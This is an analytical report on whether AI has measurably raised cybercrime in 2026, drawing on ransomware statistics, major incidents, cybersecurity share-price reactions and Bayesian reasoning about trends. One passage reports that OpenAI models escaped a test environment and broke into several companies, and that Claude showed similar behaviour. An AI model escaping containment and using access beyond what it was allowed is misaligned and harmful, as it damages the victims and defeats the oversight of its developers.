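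AI can also increase the damage from a successful attack, which a count of victims would not measure. The incident-response company Arete (2026) found that extortion groups seemed to be using AI more to search stolen files for information that would put pressure on victims.

Some of the most autonomous break-ins of 2026 came from AI developers' own tests. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised several companies. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed similar behaviour by Claude. Connolly suspects that developers announce such incidents partly for publicity. But at least one of the victims, Hugging Face, did its own investigation of the break-in, so the models' ability was real even if the developers wanted the publicity.

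Ordinary criminals seem to be using AI in simpler ways. Orange's researchers think some of the 7,500 extortion attacks they tracked in 2026 may have involved AI tools, but they found none that AI had run automatically. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, told Wilson that hackers mostly use tools such as ChatGPT for phishing, because they have no reason to spend money on zero-days when they can get in for free.

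### The largest incidents of 2026

Wilson's article mentions four high-profile attacks from 2026. For most of them, nobody has shown a link to AI, but attacks like these have added to the impression that AI is already causing enormous losses.

| Incident | Reported scale | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | $6.3 billion | None shown |
| Break-in at the FBI | Not stated | None shown |
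| Attacks on control systems at US water utilities | Part of a wave against dozens of water and energy facilities in at least 12 states | None shown |
| Attacks on supermarket freezers in Europe | Hundreds of freezers | Wilson presents them as the start of an AI threat |

The Binance theft equals 30% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. A single crime of that size could look like a break in the trend of yearly losses, even if the number of attacks and the tools behind them had not changed.

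Connolly says nobody has established who attacked the utilities, though Iran is a prime suspect. The FBI warned on 30 July that the attackers were targeting industrial controllers connected directly to the internet. Many small utilities have little money or expertise for security, so hackers could probably have reached these controllers without AI.

Even so, experts told Wilson that AI has changed the balance between attackers and defenders most in attacks on industrial equipment. Such attacks used to need rare knowledge and months of planning. The United States and Israel spent years preparing their 2009 attack on Iran's nuclear programme with the Stuxnet malware, and built a replica of the centrifuge systems. If AI can supply some of that knowledge, attacks on freezers and water pumps will probably become more common, whether or not AI played a part in these cases.

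Attacks on data centres with physical weapons are only weak evidence that offensive AI is still limited. Connolly cites such attacks by both Iran and Russia as evidence, because a cyberattack might have been cheaper and more precise. But a drone can destroy equipment that a victim could restore after a cyberattack, and a state may prefer to save its best exploits for spying.

### The fall in cybersecurity shares

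Investors reacted to Mythos Preview much faster than any loss series could. BIS measured how the shares of cybersecurity companies moved after the announcement on 7 April, using abnormal returns, which remove the effect of the wider market:

> abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share usually follows the market. BIS estimated both from prices between December 2025 and 20 March 2026, before the first leak about Mythos. If a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and the market falls by 1%, the share should fall by 1.2%. If the share instead falls by 6%, its abnormal return is −4.8%.

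Several security companies' cumulative abnormal returns fell sharply. BIS finds this surprising, because more dangerous attacks should increase demand for protection. Most commentators concluded that investors expected AI to make existing security products obsolete. BIS adds a more benign possibility, that customers will need to buy less protection because the new models improve their own defences.

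A security company's share price could fall whether losses from cyberattacks are likely to rise or fall. Customers might abandon its product because it no longer stops attackers, in which case losses would rise, or because they can protect themselves better without it, in which case losses would fall. The share prices of likely victims, such as small banks or hospital chains, would be a better guide to expected losses, although many other things affect those prices too.

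### What a missing break can hide

None of these series shows a clear break after April 2026, but a sharp shift could have begun without appearing in them. Attackers had no strong open-weight model until late summer, and the Verizon and FBI data end before then. Also, when criminals run such a model themselves, their attacks look like any other attacks.

Better defence can cancel the effect of better attacks. If AI led criminals to make 50% more attempts while defenders cut the success rate by a third, the number of successful attacks would stay the same (1.5 × ⅔ = 1). That steady number would hide large changes in both attack and defence, and losses could rise quickly if defenders fell behind.

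The absence of a visible break is therefore only weak evidence against a sharp shift. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that such a shift has begun. They put the probability of a visible break within three months at 40% if it has and 10% if it hasn't, since chance or other causes can also produce one. If three months pass without a break, their estimate should fall to about 22%.

### Other causes of a rise

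A rise in cybercrime is also weak evidence of AI's role, because cybercrime was growing before criminals had useful models. Wilson attributes the growth in extortion partly to increasing digitalisation, more professional criminals, and cryptocurrencies, which make it easier to collect payment. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) describes competition as another cause, with the two leading gangs, Qilin and The Gentlemen, changing their tactics to outdo each other.

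Smaller gangs account for most of the recent increase in named victims. The ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 58% in the second quarter of 2026 to 49% in the third. Based on those shares and Check Point's totals, groups outside the top ten named about 545 more victims in the third quarter than in the second, and the top ten named about 145 more. Of the 117 groups active in the third quarter, 42 had never named a victim before.

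AI could explain this by making it easier for newcomers to start, but police action could also explain it. Check Point noted in 2025 that when police disrupt a large gang, its affiliates quickly join other groups or form new ones. Starting a gang may not have been very hard even without AI. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) describes leaked chats from The Gentlemen, one of the three largest ransomware operations, that showed how little it took to build the group.

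Cybercrime grows in most years, so a rise is only weak evidence of a sharp shift. If the person in the last example thought a rise was 90% likely with a sharp shift and 75% likely without one, seeing a rise would increase their probability of a shift only from 30% to 34%.

Comparing different kinds of attack over the same months would be more informative. Suppose attacks through software flaws rise from 300 to 450 a month, while attacks through stolen passwords rise from 700 to 770. Police action, cryptocurrency prices and the number of gangs affect both kinds. If these factors explain the 10% rise in password attacks, they would also have raised attacks through flaws to about 330, and better exploits would account for the remaining 120. This method requires investigators to record how each attacker got in, and it would underestimate AI's total effect if AI also helped criminals steal passwords.
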